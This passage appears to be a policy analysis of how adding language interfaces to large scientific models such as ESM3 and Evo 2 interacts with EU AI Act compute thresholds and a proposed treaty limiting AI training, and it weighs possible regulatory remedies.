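- Paragraph 118 gives "training compute" two meanings. For the 10^23 FLOP test, it means the compute that directly contributed to updating the model's weights. For the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP, it means a cumulative total, which also includes work such as generating private training data.
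- Paragraph 121 adds to that cumulative total the compute that trained any existing weights built into the model.

These paragraph numbers follow the text that the Commission approved on 18 July 2025. Some of its cross-references are off by three. For example, paragraph 63 cites paragraph 115 for a definition that is in paragraph 118. BioDiritto's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for providers* (2025), a summary from the University of Trento, gives November 2025 as the date of enactment, and Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives dates in April and July 2026. Both describe the same 10^23 threshold, and neither mentions a change to these four paragraphs.

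| System | Probable treatment under the guidelines |
|---|---|
| A language model calls a weather model as a tool | The weather model stays outside the rules |
| Outsiders join a protein model to a small open language model | The outsiders probably do not become providers |
| The protein model's developer does the same | The protein model probably becomes general-purpose |
| The developer of a 10^26 FLOP scientific model joins it to a small language model | The Act presumes systemic risk, and the developer can contest this |

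### A weather model called as a tool

Suppose a company lets a language model call the 10^24 FLOP weather model in the Commission's example, as Zephyrus calls Stormer. The weather model still outputs only numbers, so it fails the language part of the test. It could count as a general-purpose model under paragraph 20 only if it were competent at a wide range of tasks, but it only forecasts weather.

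The language model is probably general-purpose already, and its provider has the usual duties. The European Commission explains in its FAQ on the Act that an AI agent typically contains at least one general-purpose model and is also an AI system, the Act's term for a complete product with its interface. The company that builds the weather agent must therefore follow the rules for systems, which depend largely on how people will use the agent. Unless that use counts as high-risk, the main requirement would be to tell people that they are dealing with AI.

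The company has not combined any weights, so the weather model's compute does not count toward the language model's total under paragraph 121. The weather model could still affect whether the Commission decides that the language model poses a systemic risk, because the Commission can consider tool use. Any extra duties would then fall on the language model's provider, not the weather model's developer.

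### A protein model joined to a language model by outsiders

Suppose a university group has the weights of the largest ESM3 and joins it to the 1.7-billion-parameter language model in the Commission's annex. Paragraph 63 applies only to modifications of general-purpose models, so the language model can be the "original model" but ESM3 cannot. The language model qualifies because it writes text and took 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP to train. The threshold is a third of that, 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, which is about a thousand times the ceiling for a protein run, 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP.

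The one-third figure is only an indication. The test in paragraph 62 is whether the modification significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission could argue that the ability to read proteins is a significant change, but this seems unlikely. In its *General FAQ*, it describes the threshold as high and expects modifiers to become providers "only in exceptional circumstances". If the group did become a provider, it would have to document only its modification and the data it used.

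The Commission could instead treat the combination as a new model that the group developed. Whether that model met the test would then depend on how the Commission read the first definition in paragraph 118. If the compute used to train the existing weights counts, the total is about 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is enough for a model that writes text to meet the test. If only the group's own training counts, the total is 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP, which is too little. Paragraph 121 would support the larger figure, but the Commission wrote it for the cumulative total used to assess systemic risk.

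This ambiguity matters most when the language model is itself below the threshold, like one in the annex that took only 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train. Neither that model nor ESM3 is general-purpose under the test, but combined they can write text and took more than 10^24 FLOP to train.

Paragraph 20 could still exclude the combination if describing proteins were the only thing it did well, just as it excludes a model that only transcribes speech. But a language model that can still write code and summarise contracts after the retrofit would be hard to describe as narrow.

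### The same work done by the developer

The outcome changes if ESM3's own developer trains the projection layer. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's summary, the one-third threshold applies only to outside modifiers. Under paragraph 23, anything a provider does to its model after the main training run is part of that model's lifecycle. ESM3's original 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP would therefore still count. Since the model would now also generate text, three days' work on one GPU could be enough to make it meet the test.

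The most natural reading is that a provider who adds language to its own model has to count everything that went into that model. ESM3's developer would have some room to object. The Commission wrote paragraph 23 for general-purpose models and describes the main training run as the one that builds a model's general capabilities, whereas ESM3's training run built knowledge of proteins. The developer could also appeal to paragraph 20.

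Two identical systems can therefore have different legal statuses depending on who trained a small layer. Paying a contractor to train it would not help the developer, since paragraph 23 also covers work done on the provider's behalf. An independent university group friendly with the developer would be harder to classify. The Commission suggests looking at who controls the weights, which could decide cases where outsiders fine-tune a model through the developer's servers.

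Andrš (2026) warns in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may also cover models that companies never release. The guidelines treat a general-purpose model as placed on the market if a company uses it internally for something essential to a service it provides to others. A commercial forecaster that used its own language-enabled weather model to prepare bulletins for customers could meet that description.

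### A 10^26 FLOP scientific model

A scientific model trained with 10^26 FLOP would use about 44 times as much compute as the largest Evo 2. If its developer joined it to the same 1.7-billion-parameter language model and the result counted as general-purpose, the cumulative total under paragraph 121 would be 1.004 × 10^26 FLOP. That is about ten times the systemic-risk threshold, although about 99.6% of the compute would have gone into scientific training.

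The developer would have to notify the Commission within two weeks and could argue that the presumption is wrong. The Act ties systemic risk to abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and a language model with 1.7 billion parameters falls far short of that standard. The Commission would look at the system's design, data types and test results, but the developer has to supply the evidence. The duties still apply while the Commission considers the argument.

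If outsiders joined the models, they would again use far less than a third of the language model's compute. The result would be even odder if the Commission had already used paragraph 20 to classify the scientific model as general-purpose. The outsiders could then be modifying a 10^26 FLOP model, and to reach the threshold they would have to use 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, about 250,000 times the ceiling for a protein run.

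The Commission chose a relative threshold because training on a given amount of new data normally takes more compute with a larger model. But most of a retrofit's compute depends on the size of the language model, so the larger the scientific model, the further a retrofit falls below the threshold.

### Judging a modified model by its behaviour

A very small amount of compute can change what a system does, so compute is a poor measure of a retrofit. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring the change in behaviour instead. The study, written for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, does not represent the Commission's position.

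A direct way to measure how a modification changes a model is to test the model before and after. Testers can compare its scores across a range of abilities or its individual answers to the same questions. A method that takes less work would predict the change from facts about the modification, such as the type of fine-tuning, the compute and the amount of data. Researchers would first have to establish how well those facts predict behaviour. Compute would probably be a poor predictor for retrofits.

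Shuffling BioReason's DNA input changed some of its answers but not its accuracy, so comparing individual answers would show a difference that comparing scores would miss.

Regulators would also have to decide which model to use as the starting point. ESM3 cannot answer a written question, so STELLA's behaviour is entirely new compared with ESM3. Compared with Llama 3.1, STELLA is a language model that has gained a specialised skill and may have lost some others. Pacchiardi and colleagues do not address when a modification turns a model into a general-purpose one. They regard the threshold as a legal and policy decision and do not set one. They also leave open how far to consider components outside the model, and their method cannot settle the weather-tool case until that is decided.

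### A treaty that limits training

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. It proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would require approval and monitoring, while smaller runs would need no approval. The coalition would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, outside monitored facilities.

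These limits would affect large scientific models. The largest ESM3 model is 7% above the ban threshold, the largest Evo 2 model is at more than twice the threshold, and xTrimo would have needed approval. Scher and colleagues still want narrow AI to continue. They propose explicit carve-outs for safe, application-specific activities such as self-driving cars, and want the treaty's separate limits on AI research to leave room for narrow models.

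A carve-out based on a model's application has a similar weakness to one based on its output, because people can find new applications for a model after its training ends. If a carve-out let scientific models exceed 10^24 FLOP, the treaty's other limits would do little to stop people from adding language to those models later. The table compares the compute needed to add language with the level at which monitoring starts, and gives the time needed on 16 H100s running at half their peak speed.

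| Way of adding language | FLOP | Compared with 10^22 | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | None | – | – |
| Protein fine-tuning run, upper limit | 1.3 × 10^20 | 1.3% | 5 hours |
| STELLA | 2.3 × 10^20 | 2.3% | 8 hours |
| Longest CT run | 4.3 × 10^20 | 4.3% | 15 hours |
| Teaching the largest ESM3 to write, 300 billion tokens | 1.8 × 10^23 | 18 times | 9 months |
| Teaching the largest ESM3 to write, 3.3 trillion tokens | 1.9 × 10^24 | 190 times | Over 7 years |

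A developer could complete any of the retrofits that use an existing language model in less than a day on 16 GPUs, which the treaty would allow outside monitored facilities. Those GPUs would take about two weeks to reach 10^22 FLOP.

Teaching the scientific model itself to write, by contrast, would need approval even with a modest amount of text, and doing it with 3.3 trillion tokens would break the ban. These limits are useful protection because this method is the most likely to turn scientific training into general ability.

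Prompteina, which only accepts language, would also need approval if the coalition counted its 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP of training as one run.

Drafters could add a compute limit for training after the main run. To stop developers from adding a language interface to a protein model, they would have to set the limit at around 10^20 FLOP, which a single H100 can perform in less than three days. A large share of academic fine-tuning would then need permission.

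The treaty would let people keep using current AI, so anyone planning a retrofit could still use an existing language model. One is gpt-oss-120b, which several of the Zephyrus tests used. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that training it took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times the threshold for the proposed ban, but its weights are already public.

Removing today's language models from circulation, even if it were possible, might not keep the compute needed for retrofits high for long. Scher and colleagues also cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, training a model as capable as the 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP language model in the Commission's annex would take about 8 × 10^21 FLOP after two years, and developers could do it without approval. This is one reason the treaty would also restrict research into better algorithms.

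### Reclassifying a model or banning a training run

EU law regulates models on the market, so the Commission can correct a classification later. A weather model that was exempt can become a general-purpose model when its developer adds text output. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, require changes and have a model recalled. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can also evaluate models before release. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the Commission's AI Office has so far relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when those discussions fail.

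Late correction has limits because a recall cannot retrieve copies that people have already downloaded, and a developer who did not expect to be a provider may not have kept full records of its training data. The EU rules do require a developer planning a general-purpose model to estimate its compute before the main run starts, and to notify the Commission within two weeks if it expects to exceed 10^25 FLOP. But a developer planning a model without language has no such duty under the usual test.

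A moratorium bans the training run itself, so it has to apply earlier. By the time somebody adds language, the run is over and the weights exist. Scher and colleagues argue more generally that a halt has to come before anyone trains a dangerous system. Afterwards, governments would have to control inference (the running of finished models) as well as training, which would require more invasive measures.

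An authority considering an exemption for a 10^26 FLOP protein model would therefore have only the plan, the data and the design from which to judge what the weights could become. The Commission can usually impose the missing duties later if it wrongly treats a model as exempt, but if an authority wrongly exempts one from a moratorium, anyone who obtains the weights can add a language interface in a few hours, and the authority may never find out.

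### Does the exemption still separate anything?

The argument against the exemption is that a language interface is easy to add. For the largest ESM3, the added compute is about 0.01% of the original and falls below every threshold in the EU guidelines and the treaty. A tool call requires no training, and for proteins, the paired data is already public. On this view, anyone with the weights can enable a model to produce language, so a rule based on whether it can do so mostly separates models with an interface from models that do not have one yet.

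A defender of the exemption can accept all of this and still think the exemption works. Grammar, general knowledge and the ability to plan come from the language model, not the projection layer. The EU rules usually cover that language model already, and a moratorium would limit its successors. The exempt model contributes only what it learned from proteins or weather. If that is purely scientific skill, a retrofit creates no new general ability.

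The available evidence weakly favours the defender. None of the experiments described earlier found that a scientific model improved a language model's performance outside science, but none tested for it. They also cannot rule out such an effect in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP.

Exploiting the exemption would also be expensive. Renting H100s for a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost roughly $150 million to $200 million at October's prices. Under the EU rules, a developer who wanted general ability would do much better to spend that money on a language model and accept the duties. A moratorium would remove that option. A company with a large cluster and no permission to train language models might then gamble on scientific training, and would have good reason to look for methods that make it transfer to general ability. Few people have had a reason to try this so far, so the lack of evidence for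 transfer is less reassuring under a moratorium.

Neither argument covers specialised dangers. A language interface could make a protein model easier to misuse without improving its general abilities, and the duties that apply to the language model might not address that risk. The risk is closer to the concern Hopkins and Qureshi raised about biological models. A limit on dangerous biological abilities would address it better than any rule about language.

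### Possible remedies

Regulators could count the compute of every model in the finished system, as paragraph 121 already does for systemic risk. The order in which a developer did the work would then no longer matter. But the language model alone would put many small projects over the threshold. For example, the PET/CT interface took only about 17 GPU-hours to train, but it includes Qwen3-8B, so its combined total would be about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. A treaty that counted this way would forbid a hospital group from building it.

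Developers could also avoid a combined count fairly easily. They could link the models through tool calls, which do not combine weights. Or they could use distillation, training a small encoder to imitate a 10^26 FLOP model and connecting the encoder instead. Under paragraph 122, they would not need to count the compute that trained the larger model. Under a moratorium, detection would be a further problem, since inspectors are unlikely to notice a three-day run on one GPU.

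A ceiling on the training compute of exempt models would be easier to enforce. Authorities could check it before training started, and later changes to the interface would not affect whether a model met it. A ceiling of 10^25 FLOP would allow a scientific model trained with four times the compute of the largest Evo 2 model, but not one trained with 10^26 FLOP. Developers could still add a language interface to an exempt model, but the ceiling would limit how much exempt training they could build on. In Europe, crossing the ceiling could require only documentation. Under a moratorium, it would block the project, and a laboratory with a good scientific reason for a larger model would have to apply for special permission.

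Testing what the finished system can do is the most direct approach, and it suits the EU because the Commission can evaluate models after training. Under a moratorium, the tests would have to use smaller scientific models and extrapolate to larger ones. A developer could run the experiment proposed earlier for Evo 2. If scores outside science did not rise with the size of the scientific model, the authority would have some grounds for approving a larger run, though an ability might still appear at an untested size. Pacchiardi and colleagues doubt that developers will soon be able to guarantee in advance how much fine-tuning will change a model's behaviour. The tests would need little computing, but scientists might have to wait for the results before each increase in scale.

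Authorities could also let a developer train a very large scientific model on condition that it keeps the weights private. This would prevent most trained retrofits by outsiders, but it would not prevent tool calls unless the developer also restricted access to the outputs. Applying the condition to all scientific models would seriously harm research, because projects such as STELLA and Prot2Text-V2 started from weights that other groups had released. Applying it only to models above a certain size would avoid most of that harm, since the encoders in those two projects have three billion parameters or fewer and the concern is about models many times larger.

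Finally, an exemption could depend on a model's training data instead of its output. A model would qualify if its developer trained it on proteins, scans or weather fields and almost no ordinary text. Inspectors could check this during training. Retrofits would still be possible, but the language ability would have to come from a separate language model with its own limits, as the defence of the exemption assumes. The rule would also stop a developer from hiding a language model inside a scientific project, such as by adding English to the training data of a DNA model that reads bytes.

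An exemption would have to allow some text in training, since ESM3 was trained on function keywords and some CT encoders are trained on radiologists' reports. Setting the allowance as a percentage of training data would be dangerous. The largest Evo 2 processed about 9.3 trillion symbols in training, and 3% of that is 280 billion. If those were ordinary text tokens, they would be nearly as much text as GPT-3 was trained on. An absolute limit on the amount of text would be safer and could still leave room for keywords and reports.
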